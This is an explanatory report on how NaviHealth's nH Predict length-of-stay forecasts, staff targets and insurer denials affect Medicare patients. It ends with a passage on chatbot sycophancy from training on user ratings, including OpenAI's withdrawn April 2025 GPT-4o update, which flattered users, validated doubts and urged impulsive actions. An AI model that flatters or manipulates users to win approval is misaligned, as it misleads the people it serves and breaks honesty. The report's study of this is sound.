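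NaviHealth declined to discuss Gary Bent's care without a privacy waiver. It says repeated denials can have ordinary explanations, such as that a wheelchair ramp the patient was waiting for has since been installed, or that the company disagrees with the contractor.

### Right on average and wrong for two patients

Suppose the algorithm receives the same data for five patients who need different amounts of care. Together they need 90 days, a mean of 18, so the algorithm predicts 18 days for each. Patients who recover sooner leave when they are ready, and the insurer stops paying for the others at day 18.

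| Patient | Days needed | Days paid for | Days short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| E | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| Total | 90 | 77 | 13 |

The forecast is exactly right on average, but two of the five patients lose care they need. Patients A, B and C together use 13 fewer days than forecast, and D and E together need 13 more. These errors cancel out in the average, but D and E cannot use the days that A, B and C left over.

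If $N$ is the number of days a patient needs and $c$ is the cut-off, the average loss per patient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(N-c,\,0)\right]$$

which here is 13 divided by 5, or 2.6 days. When the cut-off equals the mean, this loss is always half the average distance between patients' needs and the mean. Removing bias from the forecast therefore doesn't remove the harm, because the harm depends on how much patients differ. The insurer also saves the most on patient E, who needs the most care. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, made the same point to Ross and Herman about predictions based on averages: "The people who are the neediest are going to suffer."

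Better data would help if it let the algorithm tell E from A at the start. But some of the difference appears only later, when a wound becomes infected or a patient falls. In other cases, staff already have information that the forecast does not reflect. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry that the algorithm predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. LeadingAge says the plan did not cover the extra days. Its members lose money when stays get shorter, but a prescription with a known end date is easy to check.

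A forecast could reflect some of this uncertainty by giving a range, such as "most patients like this leave between day 10 and day 29." A range would help a family plan just as well and would be much harder to use as an end date.

NaviHealth's training material treated the average stay as the default. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, the company wanted case managers to reply that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, adjusted for severity, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the aim was to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay. The question is reasonable if the reviewer is willing to accept an answer. In the example, though, three of the five patients need fewer days than the forecast and two need more, so it is normal for a patient to differ from the average.

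### What the 1% target measured

The forecast became a limit most directly through the staff targets that Ross and Herman found. NaviHealth tightened these from 3% in 2022 to less than 1% in 2023. The target applied to patients' combined days, so it did not by itself require anyone to discharge patient E on day 18. If all five patients in the example stayed exactly as long as they needed, they would use 90 days in total, as forecast, and the case manager would meet the target without harming anyone.

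However, this only works reliably with many patients. One case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients at once. If each of them is equally likely to need 10, 14, 17, 20 or 29 days, the forecasts add up to 486 days and a 1% margin allows about five more. Chance alone would typically move the total about 33 days either way. A manager who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would therefore miss the target more than four times in ten. She could avoid this only by ending some stays early, and the longest stays would offer the biggest savings.

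A NaviHealth spokesperson said the target used company-wide data. With 10,000 such patients, random variation in their stays would nearly cancel out, and a company that gave everyone the right amount of care would almost never miss the target by chance. But if the forecasts were 3% too short overall, the company could meet the target only by discharging people before they were ready. NaviHealth has published no study that would show whether its forecasts are too short.

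The documents suggest that the company also measured individuals. One listed the target among a case manager's performance goals, and a presentation tracked case managers against it each month. They met it early in 2023 but rose above it in the summer. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said her supervisor told her that she had to be under 3%, and later under 1%. NaviHealth fired her that spring for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late, so she has reason to resent the company. Two other former case managers, who spoke anonymously, also said their length-of-stay numbers were closely watched.

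NaviHealth's spokesperson called the target one of several measures and said supervisors would look into the reasons when someone missed it. The second claim is compatible with the documents, but case managers would still have a reason to avoid that conversation with their supervisors, most easily by not asking for more days.

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who quickly returned to hospital. If a patient forecast to stay 18 days went back to hospital on day 4, the case manager would gain 14 days to use on other patients. This makes the target looser than it first appears, but it also means a patient's relapse could improve a case manager's figures.

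### Frances Walter and Gene Lokken

In Walter's case, the documents link the forecast to the decision. NaviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified repeatedly referred to the algorithm's predictions. Two days before the denial, the medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she had recovered enough to lose her cover. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17.

UnitedHealth now says that medical directors decide without relying on nH Predict. Walter's records don't strictly contradict this, because a different insurer issued her denial before UnitedHealth owned NaviHealth. But they show that a physician's involvement does not guarantee a judgment independent of the forecast.

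The evidence about Gene Lokken is less direct. According to his family's lawsuit, he was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, stopped paying after 19 days of physical therapy, although his doctors and therapists still described his muscles as paralysed and weak. The family appealed without success and paid for his care until he died in July 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

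### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

In November 2023, Lokken's family and the family of another deceased patient sued in federal court in Minnesota. They want to represent everyone in a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan who has lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (Mealey's, 2026) quotes their claim that UnitedHealth knew its model had "a 90% error rate". That figure comes from denials reversed on appeal and doesn't measure how accurately the model predicts a stay.

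In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case because federal Medicare law overrides state-law claims that would require a court to decide what Medicare should cover. The claims of unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair business practices failed, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* explains. The claims for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts survived, because the insurer had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The judge could compare that promise with what happened without interpreting Medicare's rules.

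Under the ruling, the court will consider who or what ended a patient's cover, but not whether the patient needed more care. The insurer would therefore have broken this promise if the algorithm made even a sensible decision by itself, but not if a doctor independently made a terrible one.

Since then the two sides have mostly argued over documents. UnitedHealth Group told the court in February 2026 that it had already produced nearly 55,000 pages and that the families were on a "fishing expedition". It argued that case managers' performance targets were irrelevant because case managers cannot deny care. Frank Perry's estate, one of the plaintiffs, alleges that the company refused him a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, but UnitedHealth said NaviHealth's records show that it approved the request. UnitedHealth also said NaviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals, because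 the model's data come only from nursing-home stays.

In its argument about case managers, UnitedHealth overlooks how a denial begins. A medical director sees a patient's case only if a case manager refers it, and a case manager who approves more days doesn't refer it. A target for shorter stays could therefore change how many patients risk a denial, even if every director is impartial. The targets could still be weak evidence that directors followed the algorithm, which the families have to prove.

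On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled largely for the families. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary of the order, lists what UnitedHealth must hand over:

- policies and training materials on post-acute care claims, and documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict;
- business documents about buying NaviHealth, including the savings it expected on post-acute care;
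- performance reviews and pay data for case managers and medical directors;
- material from its internal AI review board, and from government investigations into its use of AI on claims;
- the names and contact details of staff who took part in denying care to 300 possible members of the class.

Some of these records go back to January 2017. UnitedHealth had objected to producing records from before July 2019, when NaviHealth began working for its Medicare Advantage plans. The court disagreed, citing a Senate report that found the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using NaviHealth and nH Predict. The earlier records can show what policies, pay and denials looked like before the change, but it is hard to use them to separate the algorithm's effect from that of NaviHealth's staff and management, because both arrived at the same time.

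UnitedHealth first had 21 days to comply. *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) extended the deadline to 29 April, and Elkins granted another short extension in May without objection from the families. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then gave the families until 14 September to disclose their expert evidence for treating the case as a class action.

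The two sides also disagree about what the members lost. The families mainly argue that everyone in the class overpaid for insurance, because they paid for review by clinicians and did not get it. Under this theory, the families would not have to prove how many more nursing-home days each patient needed, which is the kind of question the court cannot decide. As an alternative, they have proposed compensation for the broken promises themselves.

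In August UnitedHealth asked the court for permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging a price that a company has filed with a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that the company had known about the overpayment theory since the original complaint. It adds that UnitedHealth named the defence in a letter in May, then waited nearly three months to ask the court. UnitedHealth says it understood the theory well enough to raise the defence only after the two sides discussed it on 30 April.

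UnitedHealth filed a second amended answer on 4 September, according to the Georgetown Litigation Tracker, so the court had probably allowed the amendment. The latest filing the tracker lists is a scheduling order of 18 September. None of the major filings it lists is a ruling on whether nH Predict replaced doctors or whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### What the human reviewer contributes

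The health insurer Cigna faces a similar accusation about a much simpler tool. PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with the procedure the doctor carried out, and flags combinations that aren't on Cigna's approved list. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit in California, patients allege that Cigna's doctors then signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. They cite figures published in 2023 by the news organisation ProPublica of more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

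Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments. It also says the checks do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Georgetown Litigation Tracker's *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices* lists briefing in the case as ongoing.

The main difference for patients is timing. A PxDx denial comes after treatment and can leave someone with an unexpected bill, while a nursing-home denial comes during treatment and can send home someone who cannot yet walk to the toilet. If the allegation against Cigna is true, its doctors only signed decisions already determined by the list of approved matches. NaviHealth's medical directors do have patients' records, and UnitedHealth says they train for eight to twelve weeks and assess each patient individually. It is unclear how much of the records they read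 and how far the forecast has already shaped the case by the time it reaches them.

In 2021 NaviHealth employees complained that one physician reviewer kept overruling their recommendations to continue care, sometimes for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its reviewers to read everything. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said NaviHealth's physicians usually had little information when he disputed a denial, but he often persuaded them to approve inpatient rehabilitation.

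Blumenthal (2025), in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*, notes that insurers said such tools did not make the final decision on denials. Even if that is true, the tools could still determine most outcomes, because the doctors who make the final decision may almost never disagree with them.

UnitedHealth could test whether the forecast affects how long care lasts by hiding it from a randomly chosen half of its medical directors and setting their review dates by some other rule. If those directors approved longer stays than their colleagues did for similar patients, the difference would directly measure how much the forecast had been shortening care. If both groups approved similar stays, the forecast would not be influencing the outcome. Comparing end dates with forecasts would not be enough, because NaviHealth may schedule reviews around the predicted date. Directors would then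 see cases around that date, so denials would cluster there even if they ignored the prediction.

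## What denials, appeals and patient outcomes show

An insurer can refuse to pay for nursing-home care at two points. It can turn down the hospital's request to admit a patient, or it can stop paying after the patient has moved in, as Frances Walter's insurer did. The best public figures cover only the first point and come from two reports that the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published in June 2026. The reports show how rarely anyone challenges a refusal and how often insurers reverse one when someone does. They don't measure how often insurers end a stay too soon.

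### Refusals of admission

Both reports examine requests for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it pays for a service. They cover 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. According to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in nursing homes, these insurers have 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Insurers denied 12% of these requests, with individual rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. The contractor NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.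 Insurers reversed 97% of NaviHealth's appealed denials.

The companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two other settings, both expensive. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities give intensive therapy, for example after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions. The table combines the two reports, using figures from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) and from *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, by the trade publication Becker's.

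| Setting | Requests denied | Denied by NaviHealth | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 14% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 68% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 73% | 36% | 36% |

Denial rates rise with the price of care. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay. An insurer trying to save money would produce this pattern, but so would one that checks expensive requests more carefully, since some patients whose doctors ask for intensive rehabilitation would do as well in a nursing facility.

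Among the three largest insurers, CVS Health, which owns Aetna, denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%. The other 16 insurers together denied 42%. Differences this large are hard to explain by patients' needs alone, although HHS OIG has not established the cause. It also has not explained why people who already lived in nursing homes had 40% of their requests for skilled care denied, compared with 11% for everyone else. NaviHealth's higher denial rate could partly reflect which insurers and patients it handles.

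AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Becker's that HHS OIG had ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. It also said some denials happen because documents are missing. CVS said it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process. Becker's contacted UnitedHealth and its subsidiary Optum but published no reply from either.

Denials delay even patients who eventually get a place. A first denial delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many members pay a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait.

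### Denial rates from 2019 to 2022

Insurers have to publish their overall denial rates but not their rates for nursing homes. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by the majority staff, filled part of this gap with data and internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
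|---|---|---|---|---|
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Post-acute care makes up a small share of requests, so its denial rate can more than double without changing the published overall rate much. The company denied 1.4% of requests for nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year that NaviHealth managed them.

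The timing suggests that NaviHealth was responsible, but several other things changed too. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee heard about tests of a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. The tests had shortened reviews and raised the denial rate. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that earlier reviewers had missed. The minutes do not indicate that the model itself denied any requests. If the explanation is right, the model made reviews more accurate. To find out, the company would have needed to check whether the newly denied patients could manage without the care. The pandemic also makes these years unusual, because Medicare relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023 to free hospital beds.

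The role of NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, in admissions is disputed. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions.

As nursing-facility denials rose, UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home care in 2022 as in 2021. The increase could mean the company was steering patients to a cheaper setting. UnitedHealthcare replied that it had begun requiring approval for home care in more places, that Medicare had changed the billing period from 60 days to 30, and that patients had come to prefer recovering at home. The investigators could not determine how many of the home-care patients had first been refused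 a nursing facility.

The other two insurers restricted care in different ways. CVS kept its denial rate fairly stable but required approval more often, so its post-acute requests grew by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%. In a 2019 presentation, the company calculated that denying requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million the previous year. In 2022 it set aside a plan to require fewer approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

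Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it ran training sessions for staff who review these requests. One session stressed that these hospitals were a "high-cost intervention". The Senate subcommittee found no evidence showing how much Humana used algorithms to deny care, but the subcommittee's staff considered the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible. This suggests that an insurer may be able to raise denials considerably with training and new templates.

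### What a 95% overturn rate can prove

The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that someone reverses, so it describes only the denials that people appealed. Applied to 1,000 requests in each setting, HHS OIG's percentages give these approximate numbers:

| Out of 1,000 requests | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 120 | 540 | 650 |
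| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversed | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Never appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |
| Reversed, as a share of all denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |

Nursing-facility denials have the highest overturn rate on appeal, at 95%, compared with 43% and 36% for the other two categories. The gap is much smaller when reversals are measured as a share of all denials, and long-term care hospitals have four times as many reversals per 1,000 requests as nursing facilities. The overturn rates alone may therefore exaggerate how much less reliable nursing-facility denials are than the others.

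For nursing facilities, then, insurers reversed at least 17% of their denials. How many more they would have reversed depends on the 98 that nobody appealed. If $u$ is the share of those that would also have failed on appeal, the share of all denials that could not survive a challenge is

$$0.18 \times 0.95 + 0.82\,u$$

This is 17% if $u$ is zero, 58% if $u$ is one half, and 95% only if the unappealed denials were as weak as the appealed ones. People probably appeal more often when they have a good case, which would make $u$ lower. But someone who is confused after an operation, or has no relative to make the calls, may have an excellent case and never appeal.

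A random sample of denials avoids this problem. A 2022 HHS OIG review of a sample of requests that insurers had denied in 2019 found that 13% met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. If that rate held all year, insurers wrongly refused 84,812 requests. The Senate subcommittee notes that insurers overturn the vast majority of denials that patients appeal, but patients appealed fewer than one in ten in 2022. The OIG sample covered many kinds of care, so 13% is not an estimate for nursing facilities, but it shows how much the error rate in a sample of denials can differ from the overturn rate on appeal.

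A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. The hospital may have since sent a missing document, or the insurer may prefer to concede. The insurer hears the first appeal itself, and if it upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer hired by Medicare. KFF points out that a loss at that stage would hurt the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes, so an insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to concede them.

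This probably explains some of the 95%, but the same independent review applies to rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where insurers upheld more than half of the denials that patients appealed. Those stays cost more, so insurers have more reason to defend the denials. Many of the nursing-facility denials may simply have been hard to defend.

The "90% error rate" alleged in the Lokken lawsuit is also an overturn rate. If patients appealed 10 out of 1,000 denials and won nine, the overturn rate would be 90%, but the appeals would have shown only 0.9% of all the denials to be wrong. They would not show how many of the 990 unappealed denials were wrong. And if nH Predict estimates 17 days, the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient needs 19, the denial was wrong even though the forecast was off by only two days.

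The HHS OIG figures cannot confirm the 90% claim either, because they cover admissions rather than the care cut-offs at issue in the lawsuit. An outside contractor hears fast appeals of cut-offs, so insurers have less opportunity to concede quietly. A 90% overturn rate in these appeals would be strong evidence that the appealed denials were bad, but it would not show whether the denials that weren't appealed were bad too.

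### Why insurers seldom learn of wrong denials

The cost of an unneeded stay appears in an insurer's accounts, but the insurer usually finds out that it refused a needed stay only if someone appeals. Of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility, about 99 end in a denial that stands, and nobody appeals 98 of those. If the insurer trained software on its past decisions and treated every unreversed denial as correct, the software would learn to repeat any mistakes among those 98. Feeds similarly lack data on how users would have responded to posts they never saw.

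The insurer also has little financial reason to look for these mistakes. Suppose it refuses 100 people who all qualify for a nursing facility. At the rates HHS OIG found, 18 appeal and 17 win, so the insurer avoids paying for 83 stays. At traditional Medicare's average of $16,000 per stay, that saves about $1.3 million. Home visits averaged about $1,900 for 30 days in 2022, so the insurer would still save more than $1 million if it paid for a month of them for each patient. The actual savings could differ, because Medicare Advantage insurers negotiate their own prices and would have to pay when some of the 83 returned to hospital. The mistakes can persist without anyone acting in bad faith, because staff who are trying to reduce errors will naturally start with the ones that show up as costs.

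CVS tested a model for approving hospital and post-acute admissions. According to the Senate subcommittee, a version built to "Maximize Approvals" threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. CVS called these "Mistake" approvals and found them ten times as common for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions. That count assumes CVS judged each case correctly, but some of these approvals may have been for patients who needed the care.

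In December 2022 a group of UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process". This would help far more patients if the company used what it learned to correct denials in general than if it reviewed only the denials patients were likely to appeal.

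Suppose it could identify the 21 people in the nursing-facility example who would appeal and win, and approved them at once. It would then deny 99 requests instead of 120. Only one person would appeal, and would lose, so the overturn rate would fall from 95% to zero. The 98 people who never appeal would still be denied. A regulator who used the overturn rate as a target could cause this result, another case of Goodhart's law. The emails show only that employees discussed the idea.

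### Shorter stays without worse results

A refusal harms a patient's health only if the care would have helped. Traditional Medicare rarely requires approval in advance, and there is good evidence that it pays for some days of care that patients don't need.

*Variation in SNF ALOS for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2021), by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, plots the length of 58,000 nursing-facility stays from 2017 and 2018. An unusually large number ended after exactly 7, 14 or 28 days. Facilities often review once a week whether a patient still needs to be there, and since people don't recover in whole weeks, some patients were probably ready to leave earlier. Stays also clustered at 100 days, when Medicare stops paying and the patient has to pay the full cost. Some of these patients may have stayed longer than necessary because Medicare was paying, while others may have left before they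 were ready because coverage ended.

If Medicare Advantage cut only wasted days, its members should do as well as other patients after shorter stays. Amit Kumar and colleagues tested this on hip-fracture patients in *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (2018). The median stay was 31 days under traditional Medicare and 25 under Medicare Advantage. The average gap was 5.1 days after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and compared people within the same facilities. Medicare Advantage patients also received about 12 fewer minutes of therapy a day. McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, reports that these patients were still in slightly better health afterwards, and quotes Kumar as concluding that longer stays "cost more but do not yield better health".

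Healthier people may choose Medicare Advantage, however, and researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem more convincingly. It covers nearly 7.3 million hospital stays from 2015 and 2021, all by patients aged 66 or older who left hospital for a nursing facility or for care at home. Medicare Advantage grew quickly between those years, and the researchers used that growth to identify members who would otherwise have had traditional Medicare. They then compared these members with similar people who did have it.

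| Outcome | Medicare Advantage compared with traditional Medicare |
|---|---|
| Days in a nursing facility | about 6 fewer |
| Days of home health care | about 4 fewer |
| Return to hospital | 1.5 percentage points lower, from 24.5% |
| Death | 0.3 percentage points lower |
| Days living at home or elsewhere in the community, out of 100 | 1.9 more |
| Better at daily activities after 30 days, nursing-facility patients | 2.7 percentage points higher, from 18.7% |

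None of these outcomes was worse under Medicare Advantage. Penn LDI, the health economics institute where two of the researchers work, estimates that cutting nursing-facility days by the same amount in traditional Medicare could save $3.4 billion a year.

Other studies mostly agree. *Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services for Length of Stay* found that Medicare Advantage patients had slightly shorter stays in rehabilitation facilities, with similar gains in function, and that more of them returned to the community, although they were also in slightly better condition when they arrived. Research from Brown and Harvard, summarised by McKnight's, suggests that traditional Medicare patients also use less post-acute care where Medicare Advantage is common, without worse short-term results. However, a study quoted by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, found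 slightly higher death rates within 90 days among Medicare Advantage members after joint replacements and strokes.

A study of one insurer before and after it hired a software vendor would address the question about nH Predict more directly. It would need to track patients' health as well as the length of their stays, because shorter stays alone don't show whether patients were ready to leave.

Insurers also track the average length of stay. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan told providers in *The average length of stay at most skilled nursing facilities has increased* (October 2025) that stays had lengthened significantly over six months and that it was looking for ways to return them to "more appropriate levels". It said its goal was care that met patients' clinical needs at a reasonable cost. But the average can rise because facilities have become slower to discharge people or because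 patients are sicker, and only the first would be a reason to shorten stays.

### What the averages can hide

The results from Roy and colleagues are compatible with serious harm to a minority. About 245 of every 1,000 patients under traditional Medicare return to hospital. Suppose that leaving the nursing facility earlier lowers this risk by 3 percentage points for 900 of them, who avoid infections, and raises it by 12 points for the 100 frailest. The first group would have 27 fewer returns and the second 12 more, so the total would fall by 15, or 1.5 percentage points, the same improvement the study found. The study doesn't show that this happened, but its averages can't rule it out.

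The study covered only patients who left hospital for a nursing facility or home health care, so it would not include a patient who went home with no professional help after an insurer refused a nursing facility. It also left out people who had been in hospital for more than 30 days, who may need more care afterwards. Penn LDI adds that members tend to switch to traditional Medicare after a serious illness, which makes long-term comparisons difficult.

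The most recent data are from 2021, before the steepest rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials and before NaviHealth set the staff targets that came to light in 2023. Cutting the first few days from a stay may do no harm, but cutting the next few may do a good deal of harm, as in the ten-unit example. A finding that six fewer days were safe on average in 2015 and 2021 therefore doesn't show that the shorter stays insurers have sought since then are safe.

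These studies also compare two whole insurance systems. Medicare Advantage plans may employ nurses who coordinate care, choose which facilities to pay for and follow up with patients at home. Good coordination could improve results enough to outweigh the harm from wrongful denials. In that case, patients would do better still if their insurer kept the coordination and stopped the wrongful denials.

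The measured outcomes leave out some of the harm of a shorter stay. Relatives who take unpaid leave to lift and wash a parent do not appear in Medicare's records, and Frances Walter's loss of her savings would hardly register either. Days of care can also shift from a nursing facility to a hospital. According to AJMC (2025), hospital stays lengthened more for Medicare Advantage members than for other patients after the pandemic began, especially for those going on to a nursing facility. Waiting for an insurer's approval could be one reason, although a shortage of nursing-facility places would also keep people in hospital.

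Insurers could use their own records to learn much more about borderline patients, whose treatment depends on who reads the file. Where requests are assigned to reviewers more or less at random, some patients will get a strict reviewer and others a lenient one. If the strict reviewers' patients later had more falls, returns to hospital and deaths, the extra denials would be the likely cause. This comparison would isolate the borderline patients, which an average over millions of hospital stays cannot do.

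### Prior authorisation comes to traditional Medicare

Medicare is now testing a similar kind of review on people who chose traditional Medicare to avoid it. Its WISeR pilot uses AI tools to carry out prior authorisation for a limited set of services. According to a Brown University news summary, the pilot covers six states and aims to root out fraud, waste and abuse.

Traditional Medicare pays for services as people use them, so no insurer gains when a patient goes without. Under WISeR, the companies that run the reviews keep a share of the savings, much as NaviHealth did when it managed patients for insurers, so they have an incentive to refuse care. Unless Medicare checks refusals that nobody appeals, a company could profit from a wrong refusal and neither it nor Medicare would know.

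Better data would make such errors easier to find. HHS OIG recommended that the agency running Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and any contractor involved. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remains open. In 2026 the agency started a pilot to collect more detailed figures from Medicare Advantage plans, and it expects to require plans to report them from 2027. KFF thinks the data won't be available for several years.

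## Chatbots trained on user approval

A feed or a length-of-stay forecast makes predictions, which a formula or a member of staff then acts on. With a chatbot, the developer can use people's reactions to change what it writes. If people rate answers more highly when the chatbot agrees with them, training will make it agree more, whether or not that helps them. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

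### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, the model writes two answers to the same question and a paid reviewer picks the better one. Reviewers cannot judge the millions of answers that training requires, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, usually such that

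$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If reviewers prefer answer A to answer B about 73% of the time, the reward model should score A one point higher. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds that score highly. Developers often limit how much this changes the chatbot by subtracting a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

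After a chatbot is released, users can rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer can add these ratings to the reward, retrain the model, release it again and collect new ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that these ratings cost the company nothing, while paid reviewers are expensive. But a rating records only what the user thought at the time. A woman who asks whether to quit her job may approve of the answer at first and discover a year later that it was bad advice.

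A feed can only choose among posts that already exist. If a man believes his neighbours are plotting against him, a feed can show him what other people have written about such plots, and a stranger may disagree in the comments. A chatbot can use details he has supplied to write a fluent argument for his exact belief, and nobody else will see it. Training a chatbot also doesn't depend on creators adapting to the score, because the model itself produces the variations that training selects from.

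### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

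OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

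For example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight of users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |
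| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

A new signal with a weight of 0.2 does no visible damage here, so engineers who tested two such signals separately would have approved both. But if both signals favour flattery, their combined weight is 0.4, and the model starts to flatter.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before launch. The update generally did well in automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a comparison with the existing version, seemed to like it. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded.

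OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. Its first statement, quoted on its developer forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's accounts don't include the weights or how much each change contributed, so outsiders cannot check the diagnosis.

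### Finding the users who reward bad advice

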